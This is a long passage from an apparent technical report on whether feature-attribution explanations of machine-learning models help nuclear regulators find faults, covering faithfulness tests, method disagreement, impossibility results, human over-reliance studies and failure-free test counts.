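The maps marked the tag whether or not the model relied on it, and on the dog photographs they marked it almost as strongly when the model did not. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence of a fault. Guided backpropagation has the highest score in every flawed column, probably because it outlines whatever is visible, including tags.

None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even though the researchers knew what to look for. A tag that is missing from the test images cannot show up in a map, so a reviewer who does not suspect it is unlikely to find it. On images without the tag, three of the four methods gave clearly different maps for the flawed and the healthy network, with similarities of 0.32 to 0.42. But a reviewer has only one of these networks and could not make that comparison. *Explainer Divergence Scores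 (EDS)* (2022) proposed a different measure of the same ability and concluded more mildly that some explanations may reveal unknown cues.

A reviewer who suspects that a network relies on a particular cue can check more directly, without a heat map, by adding the cue to images and counting how many predictions change. Adebayo and colleagues used this method to establish which networks were flawed.

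### Deleting the important inputs

Researchers also delete the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and measure how much the prediction changes. If the ranking is right, the prediction should change more than when they delete inputs at random. However, they have to replace the deleted values with something, and the altered case may be unlike anything in the training data. The prediction may then change because the case is unusual, whether or not the deleted inputs were important.

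Retraining the model without those inputs avoids strange cases but produces a different model, which can get the same information from its other inputs. At the Salem plant, deleting the temperature rise from one reading sharply lowered a model's predicted probability of fouling, but retraining another model without that input hardly affected its accuracy. Only the first result tests faithfulness, because it concerns what a trained model used, while the second concerns how much the other sensors already reveal. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) reports that studies using the same benchmarks still reach incompatible conclusions about which method is the most faithful.

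### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Twenty-two almost always used more than one explanation method, and 21 had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. The data scientists cared about which inputs ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. Nearly all thought the raw numbers could not be compared between methods.

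Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measures. Feature agreement is the fraction of the top $k$ inputs that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement counts only those in the same position. In the average rankings from Salem, SHAP and LIME have a feature agreement of 1 for the top three inputs but a rank agreement of one third, because they swap motor current and the outboard bearing. For the top two inputs, their feature agreement is one half. Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four data sets and eight models, and found that the methods often disagreed across all kinds of model and data. They then showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists. In 86 percent of the answers, the respondent either used an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

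Sarpong and Commey argue that many of these conflicts arise because the methods compute different quantities, such as LIME's slopes and SHAP's contributions, rather than from errors. Asking which method is correct therefore makes little sense until someone has specified the question. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting choices such as what counts as a missing input, what the prediction is compared with, and how large a neighbourhood the method samples.

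Random variation also causes some disagreement, since sampling methods give slightly different answers each time. To account for this, *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) repeats each explanation under different random seeds and counts a change as large only if it exceeds 95 percent of the differences between repeats. A reviewer could ask for the same baseline before treating a swap between the second- and third-ranked features as meaningful.

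Agreement between explanation methods is limited evidence that they describe the model truthfully. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train networks so that explanation methods agree about them, which lets developers control the amount of disagreement. Two methods can also agree because they share a weakness, such as testing the model on the same unrealistic inputs.

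### An impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a positive contribution can provide no evidence that raising the input would raise the output, although engineers often read it that way. The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its contributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction over the background data. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate curves, one for each input, each input's contribution depends only on its own curve.

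The theorem assumes that the input can vary continuously around the case in question, and that the background data include values outside the neighbourhood of interest. It also assumes that the possible models are flexible enough to behave in any chosen way near the case and to follow a few straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size are flexible enough. Now suppose a reader uses only the attribution to decide which of two behaviours the model has near the case. Then

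$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity},$$

where the two terms are the worst-case chances of recognising each behaviour correctly. Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 for both, and no rule for reading the attribution can guarantee a better combination.

A model with one input shows why. Completeness makes the attribution equal to the prediction minus the background average. In this invented example the input is the water flow:

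| Model | Effect of slightly more flow | Prediction | Background average | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Output rises | 10 | 6 | +4 |
| B | Output falls | 10 | 6 | +4 |
| C | Output rises | 10 | 14 | −4 |

Models A and B have the same attribution but respond to flow in opposite ways. Models A and C can behave identically near the case and still have opposite attributions, because the background average depends on how each model behaves at flows quite different from the case's.

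This is a worst-case result, and ordinary training might seldom produce such models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard data sets, none of them from engineering. They used attributions to judge whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input. SHAP and integrated gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the five tabular data sets, but every method was about as accurate as guessing on the three image sets.

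Even given the theorem, attributions are informative if the model is linear, and gradients correctly describe the effect of a small enough change. SHAP's contributions still correctly divide the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the inputs, which is all they are defined to do. One can also find out how the output responds to an input by running the model. In an example with ten inputs and a known limit on how steeply the output can change, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a sensitive model more than 90 percent of the time, with no false alarms. Many surrogate models are fast enough for that. A reviewer who wants to know whether predicted critical heat flux falls when flow falls should lower the flow and run the model again.

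Work from 2026 extends the theorem, though it sometimes describes it loosely. Sarpong and Commey summarise it as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. But SHAP has both of the properties in the theorem, which limits what a reader can infer from them. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example small enough to check by hand:

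| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

In a model with two inputs, the output is 1 when both inputs are 1, and only a change in input 1 can alter it. The exact SHAP contributions are 0 for input 1 and 0.25 for input 2. Learning input 1 first raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1, but learning it second lowers the expected output from 1.25 to 1, and SHAP averages these two effects to zero. An engineer who took the zero to mean "irrelevant" would stop monitoring the only input that matters in this case. A defender of SHAP could reply that the contributions add up to 0.25, which is exactly the difference between this output and the average. Létoffé and colleagues propose corrected scores based on which inputs are sufficient to determine the output.

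### Pressure and boiling point

Plant data often contain inputs that move together. The saturation temperature of water, at which it boils, depends only on pressure: it is about 286 °C at 7 megapascals, 318 °C at 11 and 342 °C at 15. Suppose a developer includes both quantities as inputs. Let $p$ and $t$ be their distances from average, in units chosen so that the two are always equal in the data (ignoring a slight curvature). Four models then make identical predictions for every real case, but SHAP, with missing inputs set to their averages, explains them differently. The table takes a case where $p$ and $t$ are both 1:

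| Model | Prediction | Contribution of pressure | Contribution of boiling point |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 - 2p$ | 8 | −2 | 0 |
| $10 - 2t$ | 8 | 0 | −2 |
| $10 - p - t$ | 8 | −1 | −1 |
| $10 + 3p - 5t$ | 8 | +3 | −5 |

No accuracy test on real data can tell these models apart. A reviewer who saw the last row might reject the model for getting the effect of pressure backwards, although its predictions fall as pressure rises, just as the others' do. SHAP gets the +3 by running the model with $p=1$ and $t=0$, which could mean water at 15 megapascals with the boiling point for 11 megapascals. Such water cannot exist, so the model's output of 13 has no physical meaning.

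An alternative version of SHAP fills in missing inputs with values consistent with the known ones. This avoids combinations of pressure and boiling point that water cannot have. But since pressure determines the boiling point, this version gives both inputs a contribution of −1 in all four models, even though the first model's formula does not contain the boiling point. Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions of SHAP agree in general only if the inputs are independent. The other version describes the model's formula, while the alternative also reflects relationships in the data. The applicant has to state which version it used.

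In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved a general limit for such cases and checked the proof by computer. Suppose retraining can produce one good model that relies more on pressure and another that relies more on boiling point. A ranking that is faithful to each model has to change between them, so a stable ranking must either be wrong about one of the models or rank the two inputs equally. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68 percent of 77 public data sets.

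Boosted trees, which Agarwal and colleagues used at Salem, are especially prone to this. When two inputs are correlated, the one that the first tree happens to use tends to keep most of the credit. In an idealised calculation, its importance exceeds the other's by a factor of $1/(1-\rho^2)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation. The factor is about 5 when $\rho = 0.9$ and 50 when $\rho = 0.99$.

Caraker and colleagues address this by averaging the attributions of at least 25 retrained models, which reduces reversals to below 1 percent and shows interchangeable inputs as tied. This only partly helps a regulator, because a licence would normally cover one fixed model. That model's own ranking can be faithful and complete, and the average need not describe it. The average is more useful if the applicant cites the ranking as evidence about physics or plans to retrain the model later. A simpler remedy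 in this example is to treat pressure and boiling point as one input, whose contribution is −2 in all four models.

### Explanations from the applicant

A developer can produce an explanation that makes a model look more benign than it is. Even an honest applicant has a choice of methods, background data and neighbourhood sizes, and will prefer to submit the clearest chart. A reviewer should therefore treat a submitted explanation as a claim that needs checking. The most useful thing to request is the model itself, in a form the regulator can run, so that the reviewer can choose the cases and the background data. If the applicant will not provide it, the two sides can at least agree on the explanation method before anyone sees its results.

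Leonelli (2026), writing about language models in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, objects that challenging a SHAP or LIME explanation only challenges an approximation of the model. That is a fair description of LIME. SHAP values, however, are exact functions of the model once the analyst has fixed the background data, at least when a program can calculate them in full. Even then, a reviewer who disputes a SHAP value still has to find out whether the model's predictions are wrong.

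### Qualifying a method for a stated use

Explanations have nonetheless exposed real faults. Adebayo and colleagues cite an image classifier that recognised wolves by the snow behind them, which researchers demonstrated with LIME. At Salem, the charts suggested that a model was using a bearing temperature to infer the season. In both cases the explanation raised a suspicion that people could test by other means. An explanation used this way does not have to be right every time.

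An explanation needs more support if it is to serve as evidence in a safety case. A company could validate the explanation method for a stated range, as regulators already expect for calculation methods, by testing it on cases with known answers. The study of planetary atmospheres by Clarke and colleagues is a good example. They applied their method to the established physics-based program, and the resulting importances correlated with a reference calculated from the physics at 0.82 for water and 0.87 for ammonia. The method did worse for methane, whose abundance the program could not determine from that spectrum.

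They also measured how realistic the altered spectra were. When they changed one wavelength at a time, the program's best-fitting atmosphere reproduced on average only 33 percent of the change and left the rest as noise. When they shifted neighbouring wavelengths together, the average rose to 76 percent. The same problem affects pressure and boiling point, but here the researchers quantified it.

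A second planet provided a harder test because the reference result was counterintuitive. The reference predicted that a stronger signal at a wavelength where carbon dioxide absorbs strongly would lower the estimated amount of the gas, because the program can fit such a signal better with a lighter, more extended atmosphere. The explanation method reproduced this effect, which a method that merely produced plausible pictures would probably have got wrong.

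Clarke and colleagues then tested a neural network and found a similar pattern, but they could compare it with the physics only qualitatively. Calculating the reference requires reliable uncertainty estimates, and the network's were far too narrow. Its 68 percent ranges contained the true value for only 28 percent of test spectra. Clarke and colleagues also warn that the width of the shifted group suits these instruments and may not suit others.

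To test an explanation method for critical heat flux predictions, a developer could generate artificial measurements from an established formula, using the same inputs as the real database, and train a network of the proposed design on them. The method should recover the formula's known trends. The developer could then raise one laboratory's artificial results by 10 percent, retrain the network, and check whether the method reveals the fault and whether it wrongly reports the same fault in a network trained on the unaltered data. A good result would qualify the method only for that network design, those inputs and that kind of fault, so it might still miss faults the developer hadn't thought to test.

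Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, propose explanations as a route to certification, which they describe as a move from "trust by performance" to "trust by understanding". Assessors would compare explanations with physical laws, check how the explanations change under extreme or unfamiliar conditions, and treat inconsistent attributions as a sign that the model is uncertain. Vinuesa and colleagues accept that explanations can be illusory and need rigorous validation themselves. They do not report a trial of the scheme.

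The model $10 + 3p - 5t$, one of the four models of pressure and boiling point, would fail a comparison with physical laws because pressure appears to act in the wrong direction, even though it makes the same predictions for real water as the models that pass. Comparing the four models' attributions would also wrongly suggest uncertainty, because the attributions are thoroughly inconsistent while the predictions agree for any water that can exist. An assessor would have to group related inputs before either comparison could reveal much about safety.

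## Whether explanations help people find a model's errors

Even a truthful explanation is of little use to a reviewer who reads it and still misses the model's error. Researchers have tested whether explanations help by asking people to judge a model's predictions, some of them wrong, with and without explanations. Most participants were members of the public doing short tasks online, so applying the results to a regulator's specialists requires justification.

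### What counts as help

An explanation is useful to a regulator if reviewers who see it reject more of the model's wrong predictions without rejecting more of its correct ones. Many studies use easier measures, such as reported trust in the model, satisfaction with the explanation, or decision speed. These can all improve while reviewers catch fewer errors, because reviewers who trust the model may quickly accept its predictions without checking them.

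Overall accuracy can mislead too. In this invented example, a reviewer judges 1,000 predictions, of which 100 are wrong:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions accepted | 810 of 900 | 864 of 900 |
| Wrong predictions accepted | 50 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Correct decisions in total | 860 | 904 |

The reviewer's accuracy rises from 86 to 90.4 percent, yet ten more errors get through. The difference between the two acceptance rates reveals the problem:

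$$D = P(\text{accept} \mid \text{right}) - P(\text{accept} \mid \text{wrong}).$$

The score falls from 0.40 to 0.36. A reviewer who accepted every prediction would score zero, however good the model. Researchers call accepting wrong predictions over-reliance and rejecting right ones under-reliance. In a safety review, over-reliance is dangerous, while under-reliance mostly wastes time and money.

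### Seeing inside a simple model

One argument for interpretable models is that people who can see how a model works will notice when it goes wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 2018). Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments using a linear formula. The formula had two inputs for some participants and eight for others. Some saw its coefficients, while others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments and, with one exception, the same predictions.

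The formula added \$350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms the apartment had. The first experiment, with 1,250 participants, therefore ended with an invented apartment that had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The predicted price was far too high, and anyone looking at the coefficients could have worked out why. But participants who saw the coefficients gave estimates closer to the inflated price than those who saw a black box.

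The apartment just before it was a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms, so the researchers could compare the estimates with its actual sale price. People who saw the coefficients made larger errors than people who didn't, and a group with no model made the smallest errors. The model clearly helped with ordinary apartments, though people would have done even better by copying its predictions. Seeing a simple formula made people better at guessing what it would predict but did not make them follow it more closely.

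A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave much the same results. In the third, participants priced every apartment before they knew there would be a model, and seeing the coefficients did not make them worse at correcting its mistakes. In the fourth, seeing the coefficients again made people worse at this, except when they also saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the coefficients drew attention away from the apartment itself. They also suspect that in the first two experiments, people who had just worked out the model's price kept their own estimates too close to it.

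The participants were lay people on flat pay, using one kind of model, so the result may not carry over to engineers. Although the visible formula hindered participants who were judging one apartment at a time, it helped the researchers look for weak spots. They designed the misleading apartments by reading the coefficients, and they say such cases would have been harder to find with a black box. A regulator's reviewer can look for weak spots as well as judge individual cases.

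### Data scientists and planted faults

Training in machine learning does not reliably solve the problem. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 people who worked with machine learning at a large technology company examine a model that predicted whether someone earned more than \$50,000 a year. Six had the curves of a generalized additive model, and five had SHAP charts for a model built from boosted trees. The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise:

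| Problem | Participants who noticed, of 11 |
|---|---|
| For some high earners, the average age, 38, replaced the real one | 4 |
| The data came from 1994, but the model was to be used today | 10 |
| One type of employer appeared under three names | 1 |
| Two inputs both recorded education | 3 |
| Working hours were grouped into arbitrary bands | 3 |
| Twenty misclassified cases were too few to show how to improve the model | 8 |

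Any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as finding a problem, and the questions pointed participants to the affected inputs. Even so, they found only about 2.5 problems each on average, while rating their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. The false ages produced a spike in predicted income at 38. One participant noticed it and concluded, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

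Nobody did the task without a tool, so the exercise cannot show whether the charts helped or harmed. Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists and gave about half of them scrambled charts that showed the least important inputs as the most important. These respondents had less confidence in the model, but they rated the explanations about as reasonable as the other respondents did and were no more likely to voice suspicions about the data, the model or the tool. About two thirds of all respondents rated the model highly for readiness to deploy, and scrambling the charts made no significant difference to this rating.

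Respondents who saw the additive model's curves read them more accurately than other respondents read the SHAP charts, and were more sceptical of the model when the charts were scrambled. This is some evidence for choosing an interpretable model over a post-hoc explanation, although the two groups saw different models.

### Explanations that persuade

Several earlier experiments had found that explanations improved people's decisions. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that the model was much more accurate than the people in nearly all of these experiments. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51 percent of the time alone and 75 percent with the model's help, but the model alone was right 87 percent of the time. In such tasks, anything that makes people agree with the model raises their accuracy, even if it doesn't help them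 judge.

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally good. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer reviews or book reviews were positive, or answered questions from a law-school admission test. The model was right on 84 percent of the reviews and 65 percent of the test questions. Some participants worked alone. Others saw the model's answer and its confidence, and some of these also saw an explanation. For the reviews, LIME or one of the researchers highlighted words or phrases as the explanation. For the test questions, the explanation was a short written argument.

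On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 percent of the time. They were right 89 percent of the time when they saw the model's answer and confidence, and 88 percent when they also saw a LIME explanation of that answer. Adding explanations made no statistically significant difference in this task or the other two. Explanations written by people did no better than those from LIME, so poor explanation methods can't be the only reason for this result.

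The totals combined two opposite effects. Explaining the model's chosen answer tended to raise people's accuracy when the model was right. When it was wrong, the same explanations lowered accuracy on the beer reviews and the test questions, because people accepted more of its wrong answers. On the book reviews, they raised accuracy by 5 percent even when the model was wrong. Most of the model's mistakes on those reviews were easy to spot, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants relied on it less after seeing a few obvious ones.

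The team also tried highlighting evidence for both answers when the model was unsure. People then agreed with the model less often in those cases, but their accuracy did not improve significantly, perhaps because people can doubt an answer without knowing a better one. This matters less for a regulator's reviewer, who can send a doubtful result back to the applicant without knowing the right value.

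Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone. Providing an explanation made no significant difference to either figure.

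Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered much more. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to ignore advice. In one experiment on identifying birds, people alone were right 81 percent of the time and the AI 73 percent, but together they reached 90 percent. Reviewers know a lot about reactors, but even an expert can't estimate a critical heat flux to within a few percent by eye, so the model is better than they are at single predictions.

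In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and combine 1,955 results from 420 papers, all on generative AI. People with AI again outperformed people alone, by 0.53, and this time the gain tended to be larger when explanations were provided (p = 0.002). In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever was better, people alone or the AI alone, by 0.35.

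That finding doesn't contradict Bansal and colleagues, because explanations could produce a gain over people working alone by persuading them to follow an AI that was better than they were. Vaccaro and colleagues also call the analysis exploratory, because experiments with explanations may differ from those without them in other ways. Both meta-analyses are less useful to a regulator because they combine people's performance when the AI's advice was right with their performance when it was wrong.

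### When checking is easier than redoing the task

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) offers a reason for the mixed results. People check an answer only if checking is worth the effort, and in many experiments, studying the explanation takes about as much work as doing the task. Someone who has to read a passage to check an explanation of it might as well answer the question unaided or accept the model's answer.

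They tested this with 731 people and a simulated AI that said which of four exits led out of a maze. The AI was right 80 percent of the time, about as often as people working alone had been in pilot studies. Its explanation was a highlighted path to the chosen exit. Whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could find the mistake.

The highlighted path measurably reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, which were grids of 50 by 50 squares, but not in the small or medium ones. Vasconcelos and colleagues estimate the reduction at 1.74 (95 percent interval 0.89 to 2.76) in the units of their statistical model, which are not percentage points. When they described the path in words instead ("left, up, right"), people accepted about as many wrong answers as with no explanation. The written version contained the same information but was much harder to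 check.

In a version where the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, average over-reliance fell to zero, though only 15 people tried it. In another experiment, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct maze.

A little algebra makes the account more precise. Suppose a prediction is wrong with probability $p$ and accepting a wrong one costs $L$. Redoing the task costs $r$, checking the explanation costs $c$, and either would reveal any error. Someone who weighs these costs will check if the cheaper method costs less than the expected loss $pL$. An explanation therefore leads them to catch more errors only when

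$$c < pL < r.$$

If $r$ is also below $pL$, they would have redone the task anyway, and the explanation at most saves them effort. Take an error rate of 20 percent and a loss worth 10 hours of work, so that $pL$ is 2 hours:

| Hours to redo the task | Hours to check the explanation | Without the explanation | With the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | Redoes the task | Checks it, with the same errors caught |
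| 5 | 4 | Accepts the answer | Accepts the answer |
| 5 | 0.5 | Accepts the answer | Checks it, with more errors caught |

The first row is like a small maze, the second like a large maze with written directions, and the third like a large maze with a highlighted path.

A weakness of this account is that almost any failed explanation can be put down to being too hard to check, unless someone measures that difficulty beforehand. Vasconcelos and colleagues partly addressed this in a fifth experiment by estimating how much money people thought an explanation was worth. Participants valued an explanation more when the maze was harder and when the explanation was easier to follow, as the account predicts.

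The assumption that checking the explanation reveals any error is a bigger problem. It held in the mazes because a wrong answer always came with a path through a wall. A SHAP chart, even one that is quick to read, has no comparable sign of error. If it attributes a low predicted critical heat flux mainly to a high steam content, the prediction may be right or wrong, and studying the chart for longer won't show which.

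The highlighted path also does not need to show how the AI found the exit. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, it could be a justification without being a rationale, and a reviewer could use it to spot a wrong answer just as well. To catch a single wrong prediction, being able to check the explanation against the facts matters more than whether it describes the model's calculation. Faithfulness matters when a reviewer uses the explanation to predict where else the model will fail.

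### A reviewer with weeks and a simulation code

The online experiments may exaggerate how often a regulator's reviewer would accept a wrong result without checking. The loss from accepting a dangerous model is enormous, so a reviewer should be willing to do checks that someone solving mazes for a few dollars would skip. But a reviewer still doesn't have time to check every prediction a model might make, so much of the skill is in choosing which ones to test.

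If the black box is a surrogate for a simulation, the reviewer can check any prediction by running the original simulation. An explanation adds little to that check, but it may suggest which cases to check. For example, if a chart shows that the surrogate depends heavily on one inlet temperature, the reviewer can run the simulation at the ends of that temperature's range. These runs provide the evidence of any error, but the reviewer should also test cases that the chart doesn't suggest.

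Critical heat flux predictions are harder to check than maze solutions because no simulation gives the true value. A full check may require building a heated test section and running an experiment, so partial checks that need no new experiment are valuable. A reviewer can compare a Gaussian process's most influential measurements with the laboratory's records, or a formula's behaviour with known physics. Both checks rely on information from outside the model, as does checking a path against the walls of a maze.

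An attribution chart can sometimes lead to such a check. It might prompt a reviewer to notice that the measured heat flux can be calculated from the inputs using the energy balance, as it could be in Panczyk and colleagues' comparison. But the reviewer could also notice this from the list of inputs, and would need to know the physics either way.

Before reading the applicant's explanation, a reviewer could write down the expected trends and the conditions in which the model is most likely to fail, much as people in the third apartment experiment made their own estimates first. The reviewer could also ask the applicant to mark every case with an unusual combination of inputs, similar to the warning in the fourth experiment.

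More time also brings risks, according to Stein (2026) in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, a conference paper on automation bias in nuclear regulatory review. Automation bias is reliance on automated output that weakens a person's own search for information. A reviewer can miss a problem because the system did not flag it, or accept a wrong finding despite evidence against it. Stein mainly discusses AI tools that summarise or check submissions for the regulator. After months or years of reliable results, staff may stop checking the tool, lose the skill to do the work by hand, or assume that a colleague has checked. A reviewer could develop the same habits with an applicant's model that has performed well for a decade.

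Stein presents no new data on reviewers and argues from evidence in other professions. In a randomised trial with clinicians in 13 US states, accurate AI advice raised diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points. Adding explanations to the biased advice reduced the loss to 9.1 points, but the improvement was not statistically significant. The clinicians were judging written cases without the usual pressures of a hospital, so expertise and freedom from those pressures are not enough protection against biased advice. Stein also cites experiments in which teams were no better than individuals at noticing problems that automation had failed to flag, which matters for regulators who rely on several layers of review.

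For conclusions that matter to safety, Stein recommends that a qualified person form an initial assessment before seeing the AI's output. Stein also recommends making a named person responsible for each judgment and running regular blind tests in which managers insert errors and record how many the staff find.

### What nuclear engineers say

Nuclear engineers have said what they think of explanations, but that is different from testing whether explanations help them. Walker and colleagues showed a simplified version of their pump-monitoring app to people at a 2023 conference on nuclear instrumentation and control. The app displayed the model's diagnosis and confidence, recent trends, past readings and a chart of the most important inputs. Thirty-two people answered a five-question survey. The first question asked about their experience with machine learning: two had none, 19 were novices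 or intermediate users, and 11 were advanced users or experts. The other answers were:

| Statement, paraphrased | Disagree | Neutral | Agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| The app gives enough information for me to trust its recommendation | 0 | 5 | 27 |
| The explanation chart makes me more comfortable with the recommendation | 0 | 4 | 28 |
| I am comfortable making decisions without fully understanding the algorithm | 9 | 12 | 11 |
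| I would trust the model if it contradicted my own conclusion | 9 | 16 | 7 |

Answers to the first and third statements were moderately correlated, at 0.60. Walker and colleagues conclude that people who get enough information to trust a recommendation would probably be comfortable acting on it without understanding the algorithm. That conclusion is too general for the counts. Twenty-seven people agreed with the first statement and only 11 with the third, so at least 16 had enough information to trust the app but did not say they would be comfortable without understanding the algorithm.

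Walker and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small and probably included few or none of the maintenance and diagnostics staff for whom they built the app. The survey also measured only opinions. Participants did not have to decide whether a pump was fouled, and the app did not give wrong advice to test whether they would notice. The answers could therefore have been the same even if the chart made wrong diagnoses as persuasive as right ones.

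The team proposed an experiment to follow the survey, in which each participant would decide whether to perform or delay maintenance in 12 scenarios, some with the model's recommendation and some without. The main measure would be participants' confidence in their decisions, and the team would also record speed and accuracy. But the data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study were confident and still missed most of the faults, so accuracy would be a better main measure. The outline mentions no scenarios in which the model is wrong. The experiment would also vary the recommendation rather than the explanation, so it could not show what the explanation adds.

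The full app flags for the user any reading that is unlike the training data, which is closer to the warning in the apartment experiments. A model's own confidence is a poor substitute for this flag. When Walker and colleagues tested a random forest on the readings furthest from its training data, its 95 percent ranges contained the true value only 4 percent of the time.

The controlled experiments above tested online workers, data scientists and clinicians, not plant operators or weld inspectors. Stein, who writes about regulatory review, cites trials with clinicians and pilots but none with regulatory reviewers, and says direct evidence is limited because regulators are only starting to use such tools.

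### How to run a trial with reviewers

A regulator could test explanations directly by giving reviewers models with planted faults. Each reviewer would get a series of short submissions for models of critical heat flux, each with the training data, the validation results and a copy of the model to run. Half the submissions would contain one serious fault, and the rest would be sound. For each reviewer, a random half of the submissions would also include explanations. Reviewers would have the same amount of time with or without explanations, so the test would account for the time spent reading them.

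The choice of faults could decide the outcome, so the organisers should include some that explanations are likely to reveal and some that they are not:

| Planted fault | How an explanation might help |
|---|---|
| The inputs let the model calculate heat flux from the energy balance | An attribution chart may draw attention to the combination of inputs |
| One laboratory's measurements are all 10 percent too high | A list of influential measurements may point to that laboratory |
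| The predictions jump between two measured pressures | A response curve may show the jump if it has enough points |
| The data contain no cases with both low pressure and high flow | An attribution chart is unlikely to help, but a plot of the data would |

A separate team would prepare the explanations. Like an honest applicant, its members would try to get the model accepted without knowing whether it had a fault. If resources allowed, a third group of submissions could include software that lets reviewers produce their own explanations. This would show whether the benefit depends on who chooses the charts.

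Reviewers would accept or reject each model and give their reasons. Assessors who did not know which submissions had included explanations would score the answers. They should credit a reviewer with finding a fault only if the reviewer identified it or asked a question whose answer would expose it. Rejecting a faulty model for an unrelated reason would not count. The organisers would compare the share of faults found with and without explanations, and check that reviewers given explanations did not also reject more of the sound models. They could also record confidence and satisfaction, but should decide in advance not to treat either as a measure of success.

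Such a trial needs many reviewers unless the effect is large. Suppose reviewers find 40 percent of the faults without explanations and 60 percent with them. The organisers would need about 97 reviews of faulty submissions in each condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, assuming the reviews are independent. Roughly 50 reviewers could provide these by each reading eight submissions, two faulty and two sound in each condition. At a day per submission, that is 400 working days, so several regulators would probably have to share the work. If explanations raised detection from 30 to 70 percent, 12 reviewers would be enough.

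Reviewers who know they are in a trial will look harder for faults than usual, and a one-day trial is much shorter than a real review. Stein's proposed blind tests could partly address these problems. A manager would occasionally insert a known error into routine work, record whether anyone found it, and remove it before the regulator made a decision. Repeating this over several years would also show whether reviewers become less careful as they get used to a reliable model.

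If explanations led reviewers to find more faults without rejecting more sound models, regulators would have good reason to require them. If explanations instead made reviewers more likely to accept any model, sound or faulty, it would be safer for reviewers to test the model before reading the applicant's explanation.

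## How a model can be checked without being explained

A reviewer can test a model without understanding it. Some people therefore argue that a regulator needs evidence of how a model behaves, but not an explanation of its inner workings. The NRC already tends to take this approach when it reviews critical heat flux models. How well the approach works for a neural network or a Gaussian process depends on which checks are used, because tests, proofs and limits on use each miss different faults.

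### Counting tests without a failure

Suppose a developer defines a failure in advance, such as a predicted critical heat flux more than 10 percent too high. If the model fails with probability $p$, it passes one random test with probability $1-p$ and $n$ independent tests with probability $(1-p)^n$. A run without failures is convincing if a model that bad would have had at most a 5 percent chance of it:

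$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

| Failure probability to rule out | Tests needed if none fails | Tests needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,700 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 47,000 |
| One in a billion | about 3 billion | about 4.7 billion |

For small $p$, the required number of tests without failures is close to $3/p$. If a developer held back a fifth of the 24,579 tube measurements and the model failed on none of them, a reviewer could be 95 percent confident that its failure probability was below about 0.06 percent. That would hold only for tubes, and only if conditions occurred in the same proportions as in the laboratory tests.

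The proportions of different operating conditions in the tests matter a great deal. A model might fail in half of all low-flow cases and nowhere else. If 1 percent of the tests are at low flow, its failure probability in testing is 0.5 percent, and it has a 22 percent chance of passing 299 tests in a row. If an accident then puts 20 percent of the predictions at low flow, the model fails 10 percent of the time, ten times the 1 percent limit that the tests seemed to establish.

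The tests must also be independent. Ten hourly readings from one blocked pump are closer to one test than to ten. The count of tests starts again whenever the developer retrains the model, because the earlier tests checked a different function.

### The 59-run rule in nuclear safety analysis

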